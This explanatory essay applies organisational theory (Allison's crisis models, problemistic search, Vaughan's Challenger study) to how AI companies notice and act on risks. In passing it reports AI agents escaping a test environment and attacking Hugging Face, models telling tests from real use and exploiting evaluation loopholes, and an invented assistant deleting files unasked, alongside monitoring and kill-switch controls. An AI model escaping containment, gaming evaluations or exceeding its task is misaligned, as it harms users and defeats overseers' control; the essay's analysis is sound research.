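# How organisational routines shape which AI risks developers notice and act on

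## What an organisational routine is and where routines sit in an AI company

An organisational routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of action that several people carry out together. Examples include hiring in most firms and the handover of patients at the end of a hospital shift. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rely on routines to find out whether a new model is dangerous and to respond if it is. They typically keep a list of harms to test for, run much the same tests before each release, hold a review at which someone approves the launch, and keep a rota of staff who answer alarms.

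Scholars of organisations have argued for decades that such arrangements also affect what the people inside see, an argument the political scientist Graham Allison made famous with his study of the Cuban missile crisis. Applied to AI developers, the argument is that a company's routines help determine which risks its staff notice, measure, report to their managers and act on. Rival explanations for a missed risk are that catching it would have cost money, that the people who saw it had no power, or that nobody could have seen it.

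### Routines, rules, habits and culture

The organisation scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland gave the usual definition of routines in 2003: "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". Michigan State University's website *Organizational Routines* repeats this definition and calls routines the primary means by which organisations get work done. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, adds four features that identify a routine. It is directed at a task, its actions follow a certain order, it recurs often enough for participants to recognise it, and people try to manage it with manuals or if-then instructions. A release review, the set of checks and approvals a model goes through before deployment, has all four features.

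A routine is different from the manual that sets it out. Feldman and colleagues describe a persistent confusion between the two, and cite Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office procedure for filing in triplicate. The written procedure had seven clear steps, but staff had to use their own judgement throughout, and part of their skill lay in making the finished file look as if they had followed the sequence. Feldman and Pentland call the general idea of a routine ("we always test before launch") its *ostensive* aspect, and what particular people did on a particular occasion, perhaps with two days left before launch, its *performative* aspect. The distinction is awkward for anyone studying AI companies from outside, because a published safety policy is good evidence of the rule but rather weak evidence of what people do.

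An engineer who rereads her code before lunch has a habit, which becomes part of a routine only when a colleague's work depends on it. Older theory treated habits and routines as much alike. In 1958, James March and Herbert Simon described routines as "performance programs", fixed responses to a defined stimulus that people had learned over time and carried out without searching for alternatives. Pentland and Rueter later found far more variety in how people perform routines than this account allowed, and Feldman found that participants often repair or extend a routine when its results disappoint them. So the claim that routines shape which AI risks developers notice does not depend on staff being mindless, because thoughtful people can follow a review conscientiously and still learn nothing about a harm it leaves out.

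Culture covers what people in a company value and take for granted, so it is broader than any single task. Culture and routines shape each other. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) argue that routines connect people, and that through these connections people come to share an understanding of what actions a situation calls for. A team that is never invited to the release review will presumably learn, after a while, that releases are not its business. The distinction still matters for evidence, because claims about routines are easier to check than claims about culture. Anyone with the incident form can see whether it has a box for a particular harm, but it is hard to verify a claim that the company does not care about safety.

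### Who sees what on the way to a release

Several groups handle a model before the public does, and their names and boundaries differ between companies. Research staff train the model. They see benchmark scores and, if someone reads the training logs, any strange behaviour recorded there. An evaluation group then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a scored set of several hundred virology questions. This group sees scores only for harms that someone has written a test for. Safety staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests and organise red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make it misbehave. They see the worst outputs but often have little idea how common these are in ordinary use.

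Security staff protect the company's networks and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so they see intrusions and odd traffic. Policy staff write the rules for users, deal with governments and often help with the system card, which the company publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and their results. Product staff decide how the model reaches customers. They rely mainly on A/B tests, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. These tests produce plenty of data within days, nearly all of it about whether people like the product. Company leaders mostly see summaries of what other staff find.

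After launch, companies use monitoring (continuous, largely automatic checks on what a model does in use) and incident response (agreed steps for when something goes wrong). They increasingly use both before launch as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with sandboxes (closed computing environments) in the research stage and close monitoring once staff start to use the model.

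On paper, it is fairly clear who decides on safeguards at OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

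The place of safety staff in the company is less settled. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice-president for research and safety. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported, in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, presented the change as a way to give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) discussed that report and described a split by subject, with one owner for biological risk and another for cyber, so that no single team saw all the risks together. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report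 to the head of safety. Both accounts describe a division by subject, but it remains unclear who would notice a danger that spans two subjects.

### Six steps from warning to response

Between a first sign of trouble and a company doing something about it, six things have to happen.

1. **Category.** The company has a named class of harm to which the sign belongs.
2. **Measurement.** Something measures it.
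3. **Interpretation.** Someone reads the result and judges what it means.
4. **Escalation.** That person passes the warning to people who can stop or change the work.
5. **Authority.** One of those people has the right to act, and knows it.
6. **Response.** There is something suitable to do.

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) proposes a similar division for teams that run AI agents: who owns each component, how the team verifies its work, which conditions trigger escalation, who may take which containment actions, and which events the team can observe. The scheme has no separate category for interpretation, perhaps because its triggers are formal conditions that a computer can check, whereas most warnings in a company are vaguer.

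In an invented example, a contractor in Lisbon is testing a new chat model three weeks before its launch. She types in Portuguese that her father has chest pain and a numb arm, and the model suggests rest and an appointment in the morning. When she types the same thing in English, she gets instructions to call an ambulance. She reports the problem.

The reporting form asks her to choose a type of harm from a menu: weapons, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, privacy, translation quality. Bad medical advice isn't listed, so she picks translation quality and her report goes to the people who fix grammar. Nobody who could judge the warning will read it, even though nobody rejected it. Real lists also leave out some harms, and which ones they leave out depends on what the list is for. Harmful manipulation is not among the three capability areas that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks, but it is covered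 in the governance document the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

Suppose the menu does have a medical entry. The evaluation group looks up its medical test and finds that the model answered 396 of 400 questions correctly, but every question was in English. The warning now has a category and a reassuring score, but the score doesn't measure the problem the warning describes. Categories and measurements also depend on each other, although the list presents them as separate steps. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt a test for them. It keeps a second list for harms that it cannot yet measure well.

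A conscientious employee translates fifty of the questions into Portuguese, and the model gets four wrong, compared with three for the previous model. An analyst who compares releases sees no change, while a colleague with a medical background sees about one patient in twelve receiving bad advice about an emergency. Both have the arithmetic right, and which interpretation goes into the report may depend on whose turn it is to write it.

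Suppose the medical reading is accepted. It goes into row 31 of a spreadsheet, but the slide for the release review shows only the tests that fell below the pass mark. The model scored 442 out of 450, or 98 per cent, across both languages, so medical advice is not on the slide. Automatic alerts can make this part of the path much shorter. OpenAI has proposed a priority alert for training runs that reaches an on-call person and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But such a system escalates only what its designers taught it to recognise, and the logs do not record the worries of a contractor in Lisbon.

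The head of safety hears about the problem anyway, on the Thursday before a Tuesday launch. She can recommend a delay, and the head of product can order one. He assumes that a serious problem would have come with a formal objection, while she assumes that he is considering her email. Similar gaps are easy to find in published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Ten earned at least half marks for setting out how to make go/no-go decisions, but nine earned a quarter or less for stating who owns the risk. The scores are for documents, and a company may well have a clear risk owner whom it has never named in public.

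Finally, suppose the head of product does want to act. He can only launch everywhere or nowhere, because the engineers never built a way to switch off medical answers in one language. He launches, and adds a sentence to the system card. OpenAI has worked on this last step. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, cuts a research job off from further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

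Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps independently let through nine warnings in ten, only 53 per cent would reach the end (0.9⁶). The steps are surely not independent in practice, since a danger that already worries the chief executive will pass them all easily. Still, a company can improve its tests year after year and see little change in what it acts on if warnings are lost at later steps.

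### The claim and its three rivals

The Lisbon case illustrates how routines can cause a warning to be lost, but it is harder to establish whether they explain much of what AI companies miss. There is also real evidence for each of the other explanations.

Commercial incentives are the obvious alternative explanation. On this view, companies find the dangers that threaten their revenue and overlook those that would delay a launch, and their tests and reviews merely disguise that choice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework left room to release a model posing what the company called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If incentives explain which risks companies miss, they should miss more as competition tightens, mostly where caution is expensive. The company would also have taken the Lisbon warning more seriously if Portuguese speakers had been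 its largest market.

A second rival explanation is internal power, meaning that what happens to a warning depends on who raises it. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety culture had come second to shiny products. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news agency report, recalls his complaint and lists three safety-minded teams that the company has since dissolved. This evidence concerns rank, but it does not identify a warning that was lost because the person raising it lacked rank. If internal power is the explanation, the same finding will stop a launch when it comes from the chief scientist and be ignored when it comes from a contractor.

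Developers may also miss risks because they are technically hard to detect, which would make most of the organisational explanation unnecessary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If this is the main cause, outside experts with the same access should miss the same risks, and developers should detect more by improving their testing tools but not by improving their meetings.

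There are reasons to doubt that it covers everything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus document on safety research from Singapore, state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers lack sufficient incentives and accountability to adopt them. They give this as a summary judgement, without a count of cases. OpenAI provides more specific evidence. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The recorded activity therefore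 contained signs that monitoring could detect. But OpenAI ran this test on itself, with a system it had expanded after the event, so the result does not prove that it could have had the same alert in place beforehand.

If routines have an effect of their own, separate from that of the market and the hierarchy, a company should sometimes miss a risk even though the data existed, staff knew how to read them, a fix was affordable, and the people in charge would have wanted to know. The missed risks should be ones that fall between two categories or two teams, and they should change when those arrangements change, even if the market and the hierarchy stay the same. If companies with very different reviews and team structures kept missing the same risks under the same competitive pressure, that would count against the claim.

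These explanations overlap, and routines and power are the hardest to separate. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described routines as truces that keep people with diverging interests from repeatedly fighting over the same issue. A release review in which safety staff advise and product staff decide may be such a truce. Routines are also hard to separate from money, because a company with a financial reason not to find a problem can avoid writing a test for it. A missing test is therefore weak evidence that routine is the cause. It is stronger evidence if the test is still missing after the people who had a reason to leave it out have left or changed their minds.

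## Theory of crisis response: how standard procedures limit what an organisation sees and does

The best-known argument that procedures limit what an organisation sees and does comes from a study of the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers argued in secret for about a week over how to respond. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles.

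*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explained the crisis three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is. Allison turned the argument into a journal article in 1969 and a book in 1971. The book's second edition, *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), drew on Soviet files and Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings.

### Three ways to explain one decision

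Allison's Model I, the *rational actor*, treats a government as one person who picks the best means to their aims. An analyst using this model asks what Moscow wanted, and might answer that it wanted to catch up with the United States in nuclear missiles. Model III, *governmental politics*, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal influence, so the government may do something that none of them intended.

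Model II, which Allison called *organisational process* and later *organisational behaviour*, starts from the division of labour. Nobody can watch all of foreign affairs, so a government gives each part to a separate organisation, such as the navy or an intelligence agency. Each organisation develops standard operating procedures, which are written routines for who does what in a given situation. Several rehearsed procedures make a *program*, and all the programs an organisation can carry out make up its *repertoire*.

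On this view, procedures affect a decision well before leaders make it. Leaders hear about a problem only if some organisation collects the information and passes it up, and they then choose among actions their organisations already know how to carry out. In Allison's example, the Russian Tsar could order only full mobilisation or none in 1914, because his army had no program for partial mobilisation. Staff then carry out the decision the way they have practised. Allison argued that good procedures raise average performance across ordinary cases but do badly in unusual ones, which critical cases often are. He presented all of these claims as tendencies that hold to varying degrees.

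When an AI company overlooks a danger, Model I explains this by commercial incentives, Model II by routines and Model III by internal power. None of them covers a danger that nobody could have detected. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) identifies this gap when it criticises Model I for leaving out uncertainty, since even a perfectly rational actor may lack information.

### The Cuban evidence, then and now

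Soviet planners hid the missiles well on the way to Cuba, but crews there set them up in open fields, where any U-2 could photograph them. Allison and Zelikow explain this more simply than some analysts, who found it so odd that they concluded Moscow must have wanted the Americans to find the missiles. A special unit of the Soviet General Staff planned the shipping with the intelligence agencies, and a different command took over on the island. Its missile crews, few of whom had ever been abroad, built the sites as they did at home. They set the longer-range launchers 750 feet apart because that was the established distance. They also brought a spare missile for each pair of launchers, although the Americans would almost certainly have destroyed the sites before anyone could reload.

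American analysts had photographs of sites in the Soviet Union and a construction manual from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, so they could tell what they were looking at. The anti-aircraft sites were just as recognisable, and a caption in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* describes their "characteristic Star of David pattern". The analysts were also following a routine, and it helped them identify the sites.

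Later evidence supports only part of this explanation. Heitchue (2022) still attributes the failure to hide the sites to standard Soviet practice, but a bad report and a tight deadline might explain it on their own. Sharaf Rashidov, a member of the Soviet leadership, had wrongly assured his colleagues that Cuba's forests would conceal the missiles, and the crews had orders to be ready by early November. Within days of Kennedy's speech the crews were covering equipment with netting and branches, so they evidently had some means of doing so earlier. The layout of the sites is better evidence for Model II, although Bendor and Hammond note that there may have been sound engineering reasons for it.

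The story of the U-2 flights has changed more. In Allison's original account, warnings were already moving through the system in September. On 12 September a CIA agent saw the rear of a strategic missile, but such reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. Shipping analysts noted that two Soviet lumber ships with very large hatches were riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo. They filed this with the rest of the shipping intelligence. On 19 September the heads of the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over the west of the island, but the successful flight came ten days later, largely because the CIA and the Air Force both claimed the job. They settled the dispute by training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes.

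The CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* gives an earlier cause of delay. On 10 September Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, severely restricted the flights for fear of losing a plane. China had just shot one down, and the Soviet Union had complained about a stray flight. *Blind over Cuba* (Barrett and Holland, 2012) is about the resulting five-week "photo gap". The successful flight came 34 days after 10 September, and the quarrel over pilots can explain at most the last ten days of that delay.

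The rest of the delay looks more like Model III, or even Model I. Two powerful men overruled a lower-ranking intelligence official and had a reason for doing so. Their reasoning still shows a trace of routine. They were not convinced that the anti-aircraft missiles on the island were anything more than the equipment Moscow usually gave its allies, so they may have put an unusual sign into a familiar category.

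Allison's account of the proposed air strike most closely resembles the situation of a company with a fixed list of risk categories. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a small strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which had to work out the details, adapted an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to call for extensive bombing, so the small strike was no longer considered an option. In the second week officials looked more carefully and found that moving the missiles would take six days. They reclassified the missiles as "movable", and the small strike became an option again.

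These episodes illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. Allison and Zelikow concede that new evidence showed that several of the original explanations were wrong. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that even the revised edition failed to explain the crisis. Allison had described his three accounts as exercises in generating hypotheses more than in testing them.

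### When organisations look for problems

Model II takes much of its psychology from Herbert Simon. His term *bounded rationality* means that people have limited time, attention and ability to calculate, so they consider a few options and settle for one that is good enough. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that organisations help by giving members suitable information and habits that free their attention for whatever is new in a situation.

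Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The managers they describe do not scan the world for the best thing to do. They watch a few measured results, each with its own target, and look for a solution when a result falls below its target. Cyert and March called this *problemistic search*. In its simplest form the rule is:

Search in period t if Pₜ < Aₜ

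Here P is measured performance and A is the aspiration level, which is the result that people have come to regard as satisfactory. The aspiration level adjusts to past results:

Aₜ₊₁ = αAₜ + (1 − α)Pₜ, with α between 0 and 1

The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the target follows the results. Cyert and March's fuller version also gives some weight to how comparable firms are doing. *The Fog of Organizations* (Munson, 2013) quotes Allison and Zelikow's comparison with a house thermostat, which switches on once the temperature has strayed from its setting, without forecasting next month's weather.

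The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company tests every release of its assistant on the same set of harmful requests and records the percentage the model refuses. The target starts at 95, and α is 0.5. The assistant can also work on customers' files. It sometimes deletes files nobody asked it to delete, and the company has no test for this.

| Release | Refusal score | Target | Search? | Sessions with unwanted deletions, per 10,000 (unmeasured) |
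|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 95.00 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 96 | 95.50 | No | 2 |
| 3 | 96 | 95.75 | No | 4 |
| 4 | 96 | 95.88 | No | 8 |
| 5 | 96 | 95.94 | No | 16 |

By the fifth release the deletions are sixteen times as common as they were at the start, and nobody has looked for them because the only number managers watch has stayed above its target. Suppose the refusal score then slips to 95.5 at the sixth release. The target has reached 95.97, so a search begins. According to Cyert and March, people search near the symptom first. Staff read the requests that the model should have refused, retrain it on similar ones and get the score back to 96. Meanwhile the deletions double again, although nobody is hiding anything and a test for deletions might have taken few resources.

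The moving target can also hide a lasting decline. If the refusal score fell to 90 at the sixth release and stayed there, the target would fall too, to 92.98 and then to 91.49. Four releases after the fall, the shortfall would be about 0.4 points, which most people would put down to noise. This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign.

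Cyert and March also allowed that firms with *slack*, their term for spare money and staff, sometimes explore without a problem to solve. There is decent evidence for the basic rule when performance is measured by profit. Henrich Greve (2003), in *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations*, found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research when their profitability fell below their aspiration level. It is less certain that the rule applies to safety, because a company that writes its own safety test can respond to a bad score by changing the test.

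### Attention and truces

A missed target leads to a search only if somebody with influence notices it. William Ocasio built his theory on this point in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He argued that what decision-makers do depends on which issues have their attention, and that their attention depends on the situation they are in when an issue comes up. A firm's rules, meetings and reporting lines determine which issues come up in which situations.

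Suppose someone in the invented company does draw a chart of the file deletions. In a security meeting, people would probably ask how to stop the deletions, but in a customer support meeting they might ask how quickly the company can restore the files. Researchers could test the attention-based view by moving an issue to a different meeting, with much the same people and the same evidence. If the view is right, the response should change.

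People may also keep a procedure they all know is faulty if it serves as a truce in Nelson and Winter's sense, because proposing a better one risks reopening the question of who does the job and whose objections count. The quarrel over the U-2s is an example of such a truce breaking down. The growing danger that Cuban defences would shoot down a plane gave the Defense Department an opening to claim the flights, and it argued with the CIA for days over a job that mattered to both. They eventually reached what was in effect a new truce, with Air Force pilots flying CIA planes.

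The company with the deleted files would have to decide who runs a new test and whether a bad result can delay a launch. Product managers might want to know how many files the assistant deletes and still resist the test, because they do not want to give another team the power to delay them. An outsider would see only that the test was missing, so records of what people said when someone proposed it would be more useful evidence than the list of tests.

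### What happens under threat

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They proposed that under threat, people tend to take in less information, rely on what they already believe and fall back on practised responses, while control becomes concentrated among fewer people. This is nearly the opposite of what problemistic search might suggest, which is that a crisis makes an organisation search more widely. This narrowing may help when the threat is familiar, as a house fire is to a fire crew, but it is dangerous when the threat is new. The evidence was firmer for individuals under stress than for whole organisations.

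Kennedy's advisory committee does not fit this account very well. Its members were supposed to set aside their departmental roles, and they spent most of a week considering six broad options, from doing nothing to invasion. Most of them favoured an air strike at first, so their initial reaction may well have been narrow. Allison and Zelikow think the week of secret reflection was essential to the more measured strategy that followed, and they suspect that a later president, expecting a leak within forty-eight hours, would decide faster. Lack of time may narrow people's thinking as much as danger does.

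The two theories can plausibly be reconciled if they apply to different degrees of trouble. James March and Zur Shapira suggested in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that a manager's willingness to take risks depends on whether the manager is focused on a target or on survival. On that reading, an AI company whose safety score falls slightly short would look for a remedy, while one whose leaders fear for its existence might keep launching products in its usual way. But an analyst who can choose between the theories after the event could explain almost any response, so it is important to measure the threat beforehand.

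### Can simple procedures produce intelligent behaviour?

Bendor and Hammond object that Model II makes organisations look less capable than they are. They argue, first, that simple rules can generate complicated behaviour. They take a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before it:

xₜ₊₁ = 3.7xₜ(1 − xₜ)

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, then 0.368, then 0.861, and it never settles into a regular pattern. Similarly, chess has only six kinds of piece but more possible games than anyone could work through. An analyst who knows all of an organisation's procedures may therefore still be unable to predict what it will do.

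This weakens Allison's claim that the best predictor of what an organisation will do is usually what it has just done. It weakens the claim that procedures limit what people notice much less. However erratic the numbers look, each depends only on the previous one. Similarly, a policy that responds only to refusal scores would never react to deleted files, however ingenious it was.

Their other argument is that a person working alone can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, whereas an organisation can put different people on different parts. It can also have several teams attempt the same task, as the US Navy did with a key component of its Polaris missile. If n teams work independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If three such teams each have a 40 per cent chance of spotting a danger, there is a 78 per cent chance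 that at least one will spot it. But if all three run the same test suite, they are hardly independent, and that chance falls towards 40 per cent.

People with different training can make the teams more independent. Bendor and Hammond mention the environmental analysts in the US Army Corps of Engineers, who asked questions about water projects that were ordinary in their own profession but unfamiliar to the engineers. This suggests that an AI company's second evaluation team might find more if its background differs from the first team's.

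Much of the disagreement comes from what organisations are compared with. Bendor and Hammond point out that Allison compared them with a perfectly rational actor, while Simon compared them with an individual with ordinary limits. A company with an incomplete list of risks falls well short of Allison's standard, but it would probably still notice far more than a company whose staff had no list and looked for danger only when it occurred to them.

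### Who chooses the procedures?

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) attacked Allison on different grounds, arguing that leaders choose the procedures and should answer for the results. Bendor and Hammond quote his argument that a president selects most of the important players, sets the rules, and can compel officials to present alternatives when he devotes time to an issue. If Krasner is right, blaming a routine for a missed risk excuses the person who could have changed the routine. In an AI company that person would often be the chief executive.

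Kennedy's orders about American nuclear weapons in Turkey give Krasner some support. On 21 October he asked for a special instruction forbidding commanders there to fire nuclear weapons without his direct order, even under attack. According to Allison and Zelikow, he learned the next day that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected and that nobody had sent it. An official then mentioned the EDP. Kennedy asked what it was and was told it was a European defence plan that meant nuclear war. He insisted on his instruction, and it went out about an hour later to the crews of the Jupiter missiles.

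But the United States also had aircraft with nuclear bombs in Turkey. On 22 October the Air Force put them on alert under a separate procedure, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Nobody at the meeting mentioned them, and the special instruction did not cover them. Kennedy could overrule a procedure once he knew about it, and he knew about the one he did overrule partly because he asked what a three-letter abbreviation meant.

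Krasner's objection is therefore strongest for procedures that leaders have set themselves or have had some reason to examine. Bendor and Hammond also cite Wilfrid Kohl (1975), who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when presidents and their aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it. A chief executive who has read the list of tests has chosen the gap knowingly, while one who has seen only a summary slide has not, though either might still be responsible for it.

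### Routines as a source of change

Allison expected organisations to change markedly mainly after a disaster, a long period of tight budgets or a sudden budget increase. Martha Feldman found more frequent change in her four-year study of an American university's housing department. She had expected stable routines, but staff altered their yearly procedures, such as hiring and moving students into their rooms, almost continuously.

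Feldman and Pentland distinguish the general idea of a routine from particular performances of it, which helps to explain how this happens. Staff notice that some variations work better than others, and a few of these become part of the general idea. In the company with the deleted files, one tester might start checking for deletions, and her colleagues might copy her. The company would then have a new test even though no score had fallen and no manager had asked for it.

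This is an exception to problemistic search, but it probably depends on how the work is organised. The people who perform the routine need to see its results and have some freedom to vary it. A tester who runs an automatic suite and sends the score to another team sees little of the results and has little freedom to change the tests. Variation can also remove a check. Someone short of time before a launch may skip the slowest part of the suite, and if nothing goes wrong, the shorter version may become the normal one.

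## Accident research: how known hazards come to be accepted as normal

People can get used to a warning sign much as they get used to a shortened test. Sociologists have traced this process through the records of several disasters. In the best-documented cases, staff had seen the hazard and written reports about it years before the disaster.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first to look for a common pattern in disasters. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three of them. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and killed 116 children and 28 adults. At Hixon in 1968, an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a new automatic level crossing, and 11 people died. In 1973, a fire at the Summerland leisure centre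 on the Isle of Man killed 50 people. The accidents had little in common technically, but in the inquiries Turner found the same rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and the same neglect of complaints from outsiders. He also found what he called decoy phenomena, lesser problems that draw attention away from the serious one.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner called the time before a disaster its *incubation period*, when events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up and people overlook or misread them. Turner and Nick Pidgeon later made those beliefs part of the definition of a disaster. According to the Portuguese lecture slides *A incubação dos desastres*, they wrote that a disaster results from the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. An AI company's list of harms to test for is a precaution of this kind. An incubation period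 is much easier to recognise afterwards, because at the time it looks like ordinary work with the usual number of complaints.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each Space Shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. On 28 January 1986 one of these joints leaked on *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

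In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people at NASA came to accept repeated evidence that something was wrong. She described a cycle in which a sign of danger appears, engineers officially acknowledge it and review the evidence, managers officially accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. At the next review, reviewers compare any new damage with what was accepted last time, so the standard can move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) is detailed enough to trace the cycle over nine years.

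| When | What engineers found | What NASA or Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close | Thiokol kept the design, which a Marshall engineer called unacceptable |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Managers left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the second ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
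| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Marshall recorded that this was no constraint on future launches |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring after the coldest launch so far | Engineers judged that such cold was unlikely to recur |
| April to July 1985 | Gas had eroded a second ring | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row |

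The original design allowed for no burning of the rings, but in 1984 Thiokol argued that a limited amount was safe. It calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. The difference of 0.005 inches became the safety margin. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

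One of the safety checks was probably making the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test for leaks, and in early 1984 they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol concluded that year that the air was blowing holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. But the Rogers Commission found that project managers believed they had ample margin to fly with erosion as long as technicians did the check at that pressure.

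In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why competent engineers did not find the damage more alarming. The signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some were weak, like the soot of January 1985, which people attributed to freak weather. Others became routine, as damage on flight after flight began to look like the booster behaving as predicted.

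Senior managers might still have intervened, and Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* to explain why they did not. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, and each relied on analysis from the level below. The internal safety staff depended for money and authority on the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. According to Vaughan, everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but those at the top did not know how serious it was. The Commission was harsher. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found no mention of the O-rings in several inches of paper from *Challenger*'s readiness reviews. The two most senior managers in the process had not heard of the launch constraint or the six waivers.

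### The burden of proof on the eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). No earlier flight had taken off with its joints colder than 53°F, and the engineers feared that stiff rubber would be too slow to seal the gap. That evening they recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

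Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about thirty minutes. Its senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to support launching, without a vote from the engineers. Lund later told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he realised this only several days later.

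When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *Challenger* was launched under a rule of stopping only if someone had shown that flying was unsafe, but the same evidence would have kept it on the ground if someone had been required to show that flying was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even that morning.

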